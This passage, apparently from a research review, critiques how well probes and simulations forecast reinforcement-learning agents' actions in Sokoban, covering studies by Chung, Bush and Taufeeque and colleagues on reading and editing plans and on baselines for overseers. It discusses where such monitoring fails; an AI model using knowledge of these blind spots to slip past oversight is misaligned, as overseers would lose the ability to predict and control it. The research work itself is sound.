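Overall accuracy is 0.36 + 0.24 = 60%, the same as before, so a table of accuracies would show no gain from the scan. But the forecaster now knows when to be confident, and the uncertainty drops from 0.971 bits to 0.943. Actual brain patterns are graded rather than yes-or-no, so they might raise accuracy a little, but log loss is the better measure when signals are this weak.

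The critics proposed workable tests. Lages and colleagues recommended running the classifier separately on choices that follow a left press and choices that follow a right press. Within each group the last choice is always the same, so a trace of it cannot help the classifier predict the next one. Lages and Jaworska suggested selecting equal numbers of all four pairs: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The last choice then doesn't predict the next, so 50% becomes the right baseline, at least when only one previous choice is considered. Someone who switches 60% of the time would produce about 40 repeats and 60 switches in 100 pairs, so balancing them would leave 80. That loss is acceptable, though each run of about ten choices would contain only about two of each kind of repeat.

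Researchers could also put the history through the brain analysis to make the two scores comparable. *The Same Analysis Approach*, by Görgen, Hebart, Haynes and colleagues (2017), recommends checking an analysis by running all of it on control data and on the variables of the experiment's design. Here, the researchers would replace each brain pattern with the person's previous choice, average these choices separately for the left and right presses of each run, and train the same classifier on nine runs to label the tenth. The score would show how much of the 60% a record of past choices can produce by itself under the same procedure.

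## Four Sokoban agents forecast with and without their internal state

In October 2024, Chung and colleagues published a comparison for AI agents that is close to the one missing from the brain-scan debate. They trained one predictor on the current situation alone and another on the situation plus the agent's internal state, then measured how much the internal state improved the predictions. They present the work as the first formal comparison of the predictability of different types of reinforcement-learning agents, which are trained by reward.

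The design amounts to conditional probing, with accuracy in place of log loss.

### Four agents and their inner states

The study sorts agents by how they choose their moves. An explicit planning agent has a model of its environment and uses it to try out moves before acting. An implicit planning agent has neither a model nor a planning algorithm but behaves as if it planned, for instance by playing better when given extra time to compute. A non-planning agent also lacks both, and does not behave as if it planned.

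| Agent | Type | How it chooses a move | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planning | A hand-designed tree search in a learned model of the game | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Explicit planning | Trial moves in a learned model, with the way of searching learned too | Every line of play it imagined before the move |
| DRC | Implicit planning | A recurrent network | The network's hidden states |
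| IMPALA | Non-planning | A convolutional network, which processes the board as an image | The network's final convolutional layer |

(IMPALA is strictly the name of a training method. The study uses it for a plain agent trained that way.)

Before each move, MuZero simulates many continuations, explores the promising ones more often, and picks its move according to how often it visited each option. The most visited continuation is therefore already a list of moves, such as "up, up, left, left, down", and doesn't need decoding. The DRC's hidden states, by contrast, are a few thousand unlabelled numbers, and the predictor has to learn during training whether they contain anything like a plan. So a good forecast from MuZero's inner state shows that MuZero tends to follow the results of its search. It is little evidence of whether a plan can be recovered from activations, as it would have to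 be in most neural networks.

### The forecasting task

All four agents played Sokoban. At step *t* the predictor received the board and the action the agent had just chosen, and had to give the next five actions:

(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, A_{t+3}, A_{t+4}, A_{t+5})

The baseline predictor received nothing else. The inner-state predictor also received the information listed for that agent in the last column of the table. Chung and colleagues trained the predictors on between 1,000 and 50,000 transitions (single steps of recorded play) and tested them on separate levels.

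The second task was to predict whether the agent would step on a particular blue tile within the next five steps. This event stands in for something an overseer might want to be warned about. The score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of events that were predicted. A predictor that never raises an alarm scores 0, however rare the event is.

### What the inner states added

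The predictor forecast all five of MuZero's next actions correctly 40% of the time when given only the board and the current action, and 87% of the time when also given MuZero's plan. If perfect forecasts were possible, adding the plan closed 78% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy (47 of 60 percentage points). Thinker's imagined lines of play also greatly improved forecasts of its actions.

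The gains were smaller for the other two agents, the DRC and IMPALA. The paper calls both gains moderate, but the conference slides by Chung and colleagues call the DRC's gain "moderate" and IMPALA's "minimal". Exact figures appear only for MuZero, and the other results are shown as graphs.

On the blue tile, the inner states of MuZero and Thinker again helped substantially, but those of the DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all. According to the slides, this is probably because these two agents ignore the tile. That can't be the whole reason, because the predictor could see the tile, and in Sokoban the next five actions determine exactly which squares the agent will step on. A predictor that had learned to forecast the DRC's route from its hidden states could have checked whether the route crossed the tile, but this one apparently didn't learn to do so from its examples. The hidden states therefore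 added usable information about the DRC's actions, but not about whether it would step on the tile.

### What "all five right" does to the numbers

Five actions give 3,125 possible sequences of length five, so 40% is far better than chance. The baseline is also better at single actions than it sounds. If each action is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right is *p*⁵. Solving for *p* gives:

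0.40^(1/5) ≈ 0.83

0.87^(1/5) ≈ 0.97

On these assumptions, the baseline predicts 83% of single actions correctly and the plan raises this to 97%. A gap of 47 points between whole sequences corresponds to one of 14 points between single actions. Both figures describe the same pair of forecasters, and the error rate per action still falls by a factor of about six. Keeping the same two accuracies and changing only the number of actions gives this:

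| Actions that must all be right | Board and current action | With MuZero's plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 97% | 14 points |
| 5 | 40% | 87% | 47 points |
| 10 | 16% | 76% | 60 points |
| 20 | 3% | 57% | 55 points |

Only the row for five actions contains measured results. The other rows are an illustration, and real forecasts would probably get worse with distance. But these rows show that a growing gap at longer horizons need not mean the plan becomes more informative, because part of the growth comes from multiplying.

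Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a forecast that sends the agent down the wrong corridor will tend to get several moves in a row wrong, so the baseline's average accuracy per action may well be lower than 83%. It could be anywhere from 40%, if every action in each wrong sequence were wrong, to 88%, if only one were. With the plan, the range is much narrower, from 87% to 97%.

The rule also counts mistakes that don't matter. Across open floor, "up, right" and "right, up" lead to the same square. A forecaster that predicts the right destination but the wrong order of moves gets no credit, the same as one that predicts the agent will go to the opposite side of the board. An overseer would usually care more about the destination, or about which box moves, than about the order of the moves.

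Reporting accuracy at each forecast length would be an improvement, because a single score for five actions does not show where the forecasts start to fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with "prefix accuracy", the share of episodes in which the first N predicted actions exactly match the target plan.

### Two explanations for the DRC's gain

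The DRC result matters most for decoded plans because the DRC is the agent whose plan, if it has one, is hidden in its activations. Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for why its hidden states helped forecasting.

Hidden states could improve forecasts in two ways. They may contain a plan that the predictor learned to read, or they may contain useful features of the board, such as which squares the agent can reach or which boxes are stuck, that a predictor learns from faster than from raw squares. Better forecasts with the hidden states than without are consistent with both explanations.

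Using IMPALA as a control for the DRC has several problems. The reasoning is that if IMPALA doesn't plan, its gain must come from features, and any extra gain for the DRC might come from a plan.

The agents play differently, and one may be easier to predict from the board than another, in which case adding its internal state would improve the forecast less. A larger gain for the DRC could arise because its actions are harder to predict from the board.

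Some of the DRC's gain may also come from its memory of earlier moves, which the baseline lacks. IMPALA, a plain convolutional network, computes its activations from the current board alone, so memory can't explain its gain. A difference between the two gains could therefore be due to memory, without planning.

The IMPALA agent of Chung and colleagues may also plan, so "non-planning" is a risky label for a control. Bush and colleagues later trained a 24-block convolutional network on Sokoban with the IMPALA method and found preliminary signs that it plans. Their probes could read future box pushes and agent movements from its activations, and edits at its first layer steered it very successfully. This was a different network, so the result may not carry over. In it, the one-square probes for box pushes improved until about layer 10 and those for the agent's movements until about layer 16,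 after which both got worse. If the IMPALA agent of Chung and colleagues was similar, its final layer was a poor place to look for a plan.

The test may also understate how much the DRC has planned. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the directions in which boxes will move had the strongest causal effect of anything they probed for, and that these directions contain most of the information needed to solve a level. But the predictor here had to forecast the agent's own next five steps, which also depend on which box it pushes first and how it walks there. A predictor may not learn to work that out from 50,000 examples, even if the DRC's internal state contains the full plan.

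Chung and colleagues concluded that choosing between their explanations would require studying the network's circuits, the parts that carry out each computation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) did much of this for a DRC, identifying parts of the memory that are active along a box's future path and the mechanisms that extend such paths. This is good evidence that the DRC contains something plan-like that a predictor could use, but it does not show how much of the measured gain came from it. Finding out would require removing the path information from the hidden states, retraining the predictor, and measuring how much of the gain remained.

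### Running the agent in a learned copy of the game

The rival approach simulates the agent's future moves without using its internal state. The researchers train a world model, a network that predicts the next board from the current board and an action. Starting from the current board, the agent chooses a move, the world model predicts the resulting board, and the two steps repeat. The predictor receives this simulated run along with the real board and action. It doesn't have to treat the run as accurate, since it can learn from its training data how often such runs match what actually happens.

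Chung and colleagues compared using an agent's inner state to recording an animal's neural activity, and simulating the agent to watching the animal in a controlled, artificial world. They conjectured that inner states would predict better unless the world model closely matched the real environment.

In Sokoban it evidently matched well enough. Forecasts from simulated runs did even better than forecasts from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. This compares different agents, because the researchers simulated only the DRC and IMPALA. Simulating MuZero would mean repeating its whole search at every imagined step. A simulated DRC may have beaten MuZero's plan partly because the DRC is easier to predict. But the inner states of the DRC and IMPALA gave weaker forecasts than the explicit plans did, so simulation also beat those two agents' own inner states, and the study's best forecaster for the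 DRC didn't read its hidden states. This second result bears more directly on decoded plans.

The simulation can account for changes of plan, which no plan reader can do. A plan is the result of one decision. By the time MuZero makes the fifth predicted move, it has searched five more times and its plan may have changed. A simulated agent makes all five decisions, so the forecast includes any change that a new board would trigger. The simulation also requires no theory of how the agent represents anything.

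Reading an agent's inner state requires access to its activations. Someone without that access could still run a simulation if they could query the agent on made-up boards and put its memory into the right state. An observer who can only watch the agent can use neither approach.

### When the world model is wrong

Chung and colleagues then made accurate simulation harder in three ways. They used a smaller world model. They made the game random, with a 25% chance that each of the agent's moves became a no-op, an action that does nothing. They also made the game partially observable by misreporting a position in the agent's observation.

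For predicting actions, the inner-state approach generally held up better. The results for the blue tile were mixed.

A simulation can break down when errors in the world model build up. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a box moves when a wall is behind it. The simulated agent then responds to a board that the real agent will never see, and its next move produces another false board. Under the all-five rule, one such error early in the run is enough to make the whole forecast count as wrong. The explicit planners' world models were also imperfect, but these agents had learned to choose moves with them, so they could adapt to the inaccuracies. According to the slides, the DRC and IMPALA were never trained to cope with a faulty world model.

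The random no-ops also lower the maximum possible forecasting accuracy. If each move fails independently 25% of the time, five moves in a row all succeed only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time. An agent will often retry a failed move, which delays everything after it. Some of the drop in accuracy in this version therefore comes from the no-ops, and a fair comparison looks at which approach loses more of what remained predictable.

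Real environments are more like the degraded versions than like standard Sokoban, which favours reading plans, at least for agents that make explicit ones as MuZero does. The comparison is less help in overseeing a network like the DRC, whose inner state was only moderately useful even under good conditions. The robustness result compares simulations of the DRC and IMPALA with the explicit plans of other agents, so it doesn't show that the DRC's hidden states would predict its actions better than a simulation of the DRC once the world model got worse.

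### How strong was the baseline?

The baseline was a trained network, but it had two handicaps.

The board-only predictor was trained on very little play. The largest training set had 50,000 transitions, while the DRC of Bush and colleagues learned from 250 million, 5,000 times as many. A board-only predictor has to work out what a competent player would do from its small sample, whereas the hidden states come from a network that has already learned this. An overseer who can run the agent in a simulator can easily record far more than 50,000 steps, and the gap might shrink with more data. If it closed entirely, using the hidden states would still reduce the data needed, but a plan reader would no longer predict better.

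The baseline's other handicap is the missing history. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) forecasts agents' actions from behaviour alone, and one of its comparison models shows what a stronger baseline could look like. This model is a recurrent network trained on recordings of agents moving coloured blocks around a grid. It receives the observations from the start of the episode up to the present and is tested on predicting the next action or a run of actions about ten steps ahead. Researchers could train the same kind of predictor on the DRC's games and then add the hidden states.

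The missing history would matter even more in games where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96×96 map of which the agent sees a 9×11 window. They used a linear model to predict, from the 512 numbers in the agent's hidden state, how far and in which direction it would move over a given number of steps. They fitted the model on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. Their baseline assumed an average displacement. But an agent that has walked east for ten steps will probably keep walking east for a while, so its recent positions would also help predict where it goes. Beating the average displacement therefore shows only that future positions can be decoded from the hidden state. In some experiments,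 they also trained the network to output the agent's position, which makes positions easier to decode for reasons unrelated to planning.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) takes up one part of the design. It trained new Sokoban networks of different depths and decoded their planned moves on 906 levels that all four networks had solved. A four-layer network began with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few steps and solved nearly as many levels. Using the same levels for every network is an improvement, since differences in the plans can't come from differences in the puzzles. But the paper compares the networks only with each other and doesn't include a board-only forecaster.

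*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) applied forecasting to language models that reason in writing before they answer. Its forecasters read one piece of this reasoning and predict, for example, whether the model would be consistent if it ran again. They beat both simple text-based predictors and probes at a single location in the network, but their success depended on starting as copies of the model they were forecasting. A useful Sokoban baseline would likewise start as a copy of the DRC and receive every board since the start of the level, so that it could compute the DRC's features for itself. Predictors given the recorded hidden states would then no longer be alone in benefiting from what the DRC had learned. Any gain by the copy over an ordinary board-only predictor would show how much of the hidden states' original advantage came from the DRC's training.

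## Plans read square by square from a Sokoban network

Chung and colleagues gave their predictor the DRC's hidden states without specifying which information it should use. Bush and colleagues began with a guess about the form a plan would take. Because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, and the DRC's memory has a position for every square of the board, a plan might consist of many small facts about individual squares. They picked two such facts and trained linear probes to detect them.

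### Two labels for every square

Agent Approach Direction is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto a given square. Box Push Direction is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each label is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event doesn't happen before the episode ends.

Take a board of three rows and three columns with a single box. The agent stands at the left end of the middle row, the box is in the centre, and the target is in the bottom right corner. Four moves solve it. The agent goes right, pushing the box to the edge, then up, right, and down, which pushes the box onto the target. At the start, the squares have these labels, with the agent's direction before the slash and the box's after it:

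| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | never / never | up / never | right / never |
| Middle row | never / never | right / right | down / down |
| Bottom row | never / never | never / never | never / never |

The labels describe only future moves, so after the first move both labels on the centre square change to "never", because the agent won't return there and no other box will leave that square. On a square that holds a box, the two labels agree, because the agent can only step there by pushing the box ahead of it.

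The labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the episode ends. Bush and colleagues ran their trained agent on 3,000 levels, which gave about 106,600 steps of training data for the probes, and on 1,000 other levels to test them.

### Scores against the raw board

A 1×1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers at the matching position in one layer's memory. A 3×3 probe also receives the eight surrounding positions, so it has 288 inputs and 1,440 weights. Each probe's baseline is a linear probe of the same patch size trained on the raw board. Each square on the raw board is one of seven types: a wall, empty floor, a box, the agent, an empty target, a box on a target, or the agent on a target. The 1×1 baseline has one input per type, exactly one of which is nonzero, and the 3×3 baseline has 63 inputs.

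These are the F1 scores for each label, using the second of the network's three layers:

| | 1×1, activations | 1×1, board | 3×3, activations | 3×3, board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent Approach Direction** | | | | |
| Up | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Down | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Left | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Right | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Never | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
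| **Box Push Direction** | | | | |
| Up | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Down | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Left | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Never | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

3×3 probes on the network's activations score about 0.87 for the agent's directions, compared with 0.35 for probes on the board. For the boxes' directions, the scores are about 0.93 and 0.41. Both kinds of probe predict "never" easily because, judging by the published precision and recall, roughly nine squares in ten carry that label for boxes.

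The zeros are less dramatic than they look. The 1×1 baseline has only seven possible inputs, one for each kind of square, so it must make the same prediction for every box that isn't on a target. Its scores fit a rule that predicts "right" for all of those boxes and "never" for practically everything else. When it predicts "right", it is correct 27% of the time for both labels, about what guessing among four directions would achieve. It scores zero on up, down and left because it never predicts them.

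### A baseline that improves as it sees more

Letting the baseline see eight more squares helps it a great deal. Averaging the class scores gives these macro F1 values:

| | 1×1 | 3×3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent direction, activations | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agent direction, board | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box direction, activations | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Box direction, board | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The activations' lead shrinks from 0.63 to 0.43 for the agent and from 0.68 to 0.42 for the boxes, though the network and its plans are the same. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the first author's own summary of the work, compares probe scores above 0.8 and 0.86 with the 1×1 baselines of 0.2 and 0.25, which make the gap look largest.

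Bush and colleagues also tried patches of 5×5 and 7×7 squares. The probes on the activations gained little from the extra squares compared with the probes on the board. The researchers take this as evidence that the network stores information about a square at that square's own position, which is reasonable. But it also means that the activation probes' lead over the board probes kept shrinking as the patches grew. Even a 7×7 patch never covers all 64 squares of the board, and it covers only 16 when centred on a corner square.

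The baseline is also limited because it is linear, and a bigger patch doesn't change that. An empty target to the right of a box is a good reason to push the box right if the agent can get to the square on the box's left, but not if that square is a wall. A linear model has to give the target the same weight in both cases.

The network has neither limitation. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, and nine layers of computation precede every move, so a signal can cross the 8×8 board before the agent first acts. As a shortcut, every layer also takes the average and maximum of its output over the whole board after each tick, transforms them, and feeds the result back to all positions on the next tick. The 32 numbers at one position can therefore reflect a distant target, a blocked corridor, or a decision computed several moves ago. This gives a 1×1 probe on the activations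 far more information than its baseline, which receives only the contents of one square.

Bush and colleagues included the baseline to check that the probes weren't computing the labels themselves. It shows clearly that a linear probe can't derive a box's route from the nearby squares, so the network must have computed most of what the probes decode. They didn't train a capable forecaster on the whole board, so their results don't show how well one could predict the same labels. Chung and colleagues did train a baseline, which was harder to beat, and the DRC's hidden states improved on it only moderately.

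### Predicting the next moves instead

An overseer usually wants to know what the agent will do next, and the square labels don't show this directly. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. Each probe received one layer's memory for the entire board (2,048 numbers) and had 10,240 weights. The baseline was a linear probe on the entire raw board.

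The activations still predicted better than the board did, but only by a small margin. The network had seemed much easier to read when the label was a box's direction.

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't plan by storing a list of its coming moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They attribute the probes' small lead to partial information about those moves in the square labels. In their view, the probes can't read the moves directly from the plan, because it usually contains several paths and doesn't make clear which one the agent will follow.

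A probe can accurately predict where the boxes will end up and still predict the agent's next action poorly. If the agent is standing between two boxes, with a target just beyond each, the left box has to go left and the right box has to go right. Their Box Push Direction labels are the same whichever box the agent pushes first, so a probe could get both labels right without indicating which way the agent will move next.

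This explanation is plausible, but the baselines also had different inputs. The baseline for square labels received at most a patch of the board, while the one for future actions received the whole board. The fuller input may account for part of the smaller gap for actions. Training a linear probe to predict the square labels from the whole board would have separated the effect of the input from that of the label. The scores also aren't directly comparable, since Bush and colleagues measured accuracy for the actions and macro F1 for the squares.

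A linear probe may also be the wrong tool for reading actions, because turning an arrow into a move requires combining it with the agent's position. An arrow pointing right matters for the next step only if the agent is standing just to the left of it. The DRC itself passes its top layer's output and the encoded board through a nonlinear layer before it scores the actions. The weak result is therefore good evidence that the memory doesn't hold a list of future moves in linear form, but a larger model might predict actions better from the same memory.

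Smaller changes to the labels affected the probes' scores less. The 1×1 probes did moderately worse when Bush and colleagues recorded the direction in which the agent leaves a square instead of the one in which it arrives. They did slightly worse when the labels recorded how a box arrives instead of how it leaves. Scores rose a little when the labels left out direction and recorded only whether the agent or a box would use the square again.

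In another game, whether the researchers found a plan depended on the label they used. They trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and found little sign of Agent Approach Direction. After some experimentation, they tried labels that cover only the next 16 steps, and probes could then decode which squares the agent would visit. The agent seems to plan only as far as some nearby goal, such as a power pill, so a label that runs to the end of the episode covers much more than the plan does. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary, and a label chosen because it scored well needs to be tested on new data.

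### Giving the agent time to think

Bush and colleagues found evidence that the labels belong to a planning process by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so a forecaster that sees only the current board has to make the same prediction throughout. The improvement must come from the network's own computation. The decoded plan may still be no more accurate than the board-based forecast, because a good forecaster might have predicted the eventual route from the start.

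The Cutoff levels show how much waiting can matter. In each, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent must first push the near box out of the way. Bush and colleagues designed 25 of these levels and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection. The agent solves none of the 200 by default, but solves the vast majority when given enough time to think.

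In a related set of levels, the agent needed more time when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with a 2-square corridor without any thinking steps, but needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor. Plans decoded from several of the 14-square levels suggest why. At first, the plan is to push the near box onto the target. Over the next ticks, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and once it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to moving the box aside.

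These levels are useful for forecasting because the same board can lead to opposite first pushes, depending on how long the agent has waited. A forecaster with the history could count the idle steps and might learn how many the agent needs for a given corridor. When the agent hasn't waited, a forecaster that had seen it fall for the trap in a few Cutoff levels would probably predict the same mistake in the others. Bush and colleagues didn't score any forecasts on these levels, so their results don't show how the plan would compare with either forecaster.

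The researchers tested whether editing the memory could replace the thinking time. One edit marked the target at the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, heading into the corridor. The other marked the near box as one to push aside. Both edits could get the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed, but in different layers. In the second layer, the path edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than adding a random vector. In the third layer, the box edit worked much better than the path edit. This is evidence that the agent uses the decoded information, and that the information's influence depends on which layer it appears in.

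### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues also changed some levels while the agent was playing. In one set of examples, they added a wall that blocked a box's planned route. In all five examples they present, the decoded plan shifted to another route over the following steps.

Removing a wall had a less consistent effect. It gave a box a shorter route than the planned one, and the plan switched to the shorter route in three of the five examples but kept the longer one in the other two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

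These two cases come close to what a comparison of forecasts needs, because a forecaster that assumes sensible play would predict the new shortcut, while the decoded plan predicts the detour. As with the DRC's pacing, the current board alone isn't enough to tell which route the agent will take, since it looks the same whether the wall has just vanished or was never there. A baseline that also sees the earlier boards could learn that this agent sometimes ignores such changes. The changed-wall examples show that plans respond to events but occasionally fail to. Because there are only a handful of them, all built by hand, and no forecasts were scored, they can't show how often reading the plan would have predicted the agent better.

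### Steering the agent onto a longer route

The strongest evidence that the agent uses its plans comes from two more sets of 200 levels, each again made from 25 designs. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In Box-Shortcut levels, which include the opening Sokoban example, it can push one box to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route in both types of level.

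To edit the plan, the researchers used the probe's own weights. A 1×1 probe has 32 weights for each label, one per activation. Adding them to the activations at a square makes those activations look more like the ones at a square with that label:

new activations = old activations + weights for the chosen label

They added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had set off along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with random weights of similar size. The table gives success rates, averaged over five probes:

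| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than random weights in every layer, so the agent's behaviour depends on the specific directions they found. But random weights also worked in about 30% of cases in most layers, and in Agent-Shortcut levels their success varied greatly from one set to the next. Disturbing the memory along the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The fairest measure of the probes' contribution is their lead over random weights, which for box routes is 25 percentage points in the first layer and 77 in the third.

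The edits worked less well when Bush and colleagues marked only the long route and left out the "never" part, which closed the short one. Success fell in both sets of levels, and much more in the Agent-Shortcut ones. They infer that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding squares it has ruled out, and plans the boxes' routes differently. Very strong edits also failed, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

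The layer that is easiest to read isn't always the best to edit. For boxes, the 1×1 probes' F1, averaged over the four directions, was 0.92 in the second layer and 0.84 in the third, yet edits worked better in the third. Bush and colleagues found a clearer example in a DRC with nine layers and one tick, where box directions were slightly easier to decode from layer 8 than from layer 6, but editing layer 6 changed the agent's behaviour far more often. They suspect that several layers carry the plan but only one can alter it.

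All of these levels offer two clear routes, which gives an edit a good chance of working. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited plans on standard hard levels, which were not designed to offer that choice.

Comparing the two forecasts on an edited episode would be unfair. Once the researchers have written the long route into the memory, a probe can read it there, while someone watching the board would wrongly expect the short route. The probe would predict much better, but only because the researchers had put the cause of the detour where the observer couldn't see it.

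## A fifty-step forecast and its limited control over action

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and tried probes and edits like those of Bush and colleagues on hard levels from the standard collection. Their probe for box directions gets at least 90% of box moves right 50 steps before they happen, in a game that ends after 120 steps at most. The paper doesn't test how far ahead someone watching the board could predict these moves, though 50 steps seems unlikely.

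### A plan that depends on future boards

The paper calls a plan "causally represented" if it meets two conditions. Let z be the network's current activations, s the board at some later step, a the agent's action at that step, and m a simple model such as a linear probe.

- Prediction: m(z, s) matches a with sufficient accuracy, on average over later steps.
- Causality: when researchers change z, the agent's later actions change with it, so that m applied to the new z still matches them.

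These conditions correspond to decodability and causal effect. Neither mentions a baseline, so a plan can meet both without giving any predictive advantage.

The model m receives the later board as well as the present activations. In practice, the arrow on a square shows which direction a box will leave it, if there is a box there to push, but not when. Chung and colleagues set a harder task in this respect, because their predictor had to predict the next five actions without any information about the boards in between.

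### What the 90% counts

The 90% is a share of the box moves that actually took place. A move counts as a success if the probe already had its direction right 50 steps earlier. An arrow on a square that no box ever crosses is also a mistake, but it doesn't lower this figure. It does lower the probe's F1 score, which is 86.4 out of 100. (Taufeeque and colleagues pool the labels before computing F1, whereas Bush and colleagues' macro F1 averages over them, so the two teams' scores aren't comparable.)

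The training and test data come from the hard set, the roughly 3,400 levels left after Guez and colleagues removed those that increasingly well-trained DRCs could solve. A 50-step forecast needs long levels, and the median solution in the ordinary training set takes only 30 steps. The probe reads 192 numbers for each square, 64 from each of the three layers.

Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then. That makes sense for studying what the network represents once it has a plan, but those steps matter to an overseer because one careless push can lose the level. The probe also does much worse early on. On hard levels, its F1 was only 51 at the moments when the agent starts pacing, most of which fall in the first five steps, compared with 68 at the same point in episodes without pacing.

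### Distant moves that the board gives away

The paper does not compare the box probe with a baseline that uses only observations, in either the main text or the appendices. Its only baseline that ignores activations is for a different probe, which tries to detect whether the agent is pacing. The 50-step result therefore shows that the information can be decoded from the agent's activations, but not whether the probe predicts better than observations alone would.

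A forecaster who saw only the board could get many distant moves right, because the walls often determine a box's direction long before the agent pushes it. A box on the bottom row can never leave that row, since the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it up. If the only target on the row is to the left, the box has to go left. A box in a one-square-wide corridor can only move along it, and the last push onto a target at a dead end can only go in one direction. Such moves are as easy to forecast at 50 steps as at 5, because the arrows don't show when a move will happen.

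The board is less useful for predicting the agent's moves when a box can reach several targets, when two routes are equally good, or when the agent is about to make a mistake. How much the probe adds depends on how common these cases are, and nobody has published that figure. Suppose the walls determined 70% of distant moves and a forecaster guessed half of the rest correctly. The forecaster would score 85%, and a probe with 90% accuracy would be only slightly better. If the walls determined 30%, the forecaster would score 65%, and the same probe would be much better.

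An appendix contains some indirect evidence from a ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues also trained. A ResNet is a convolutional network without memory, so it computes everything afresh from the current board. A probe on its activations predicted 80% of its box moves 50 steps ahead, using only information the network had worked out from that board. This figure can't be subtracted from the DRC's 90%, because it is for the ResNet's own moves on easier levels. But it shows that a good enough predictor that sees only the current board can foresee most of a Sokoban agent's box moves 50 steps ahead, at least when that agent has no memory.

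The missing baseline matters even more in the foraging game ForageWorld. Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded their agents' future positions, measured from the starting point, better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. Their only baseline, an average displacement, ignores the agent's current position. An agent that sleeps about a quarter of the time usually won't get far across the map in 50 steps, so its current position is a decent forecast of its future one.

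The decoder may have relied on information about the agent's current position. It could recover past positions over the same range as future ones, and its accuracy fell to chance in agents without extra training to report their current position. Accuracy was also at chance when the researchers measured positions relative to the agent instead of the starting point. These results fit a memory that tracks where the agent is and contains little information that a linear decoder can extract about where it will go next.

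### Forecasts and control, probe by probe

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the causal effect of four probes. Two predict the directions of boxes and of the agent, using labels like those of Bush and colleagues. The other two predict which box the agent will move next and the target where it will next place a box, which gives some of the order that arrows lack.

| Probe | Forecast (F1) | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
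|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits after which the agent acted as the edit intended. Box directions rank first in every column, but among the other probes a good forecast is a poor guide to control. The next-box probe has an F1 of 74.2, yet about 19 in 20 edits based on it fail. It would also be easy to match from behaviour alone, because an agent often pushes the same box several squares in a row. "The box it pushed last" would be a sensible guess, but the paper doesn't report how often that guess is right.

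The edits differ from those of Bush and colleagues, who added the probe's weights to the activations whatever the activations already were. Taufeeque and colleagues choose a target score, α, and make the smallest change that reaches it:

new activations = old activations + p × max(0, α − score) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the list of the probe's weights for the chosen label, the score is the probe's current output for that label, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Take a probe with two weights, 3 and 4, and activations of 1 and 1. The score is 3 + 4 = 7 and ‖p‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. To reach α = 30, the edit adds 23/25 of each weight to the matching activation, which gives activations of 3.76 and 4.68 and a score of 30. If the score had already been 35, the edit would have changed nothing. For the direction probes, the researchers also set the scores of the competing labels to zero.

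They searched for the α that worked best for each probe. If α is too low, the agent carries on as before, and if it is too high, the agent starts acting at random.

### Unused plans and clumsy edits

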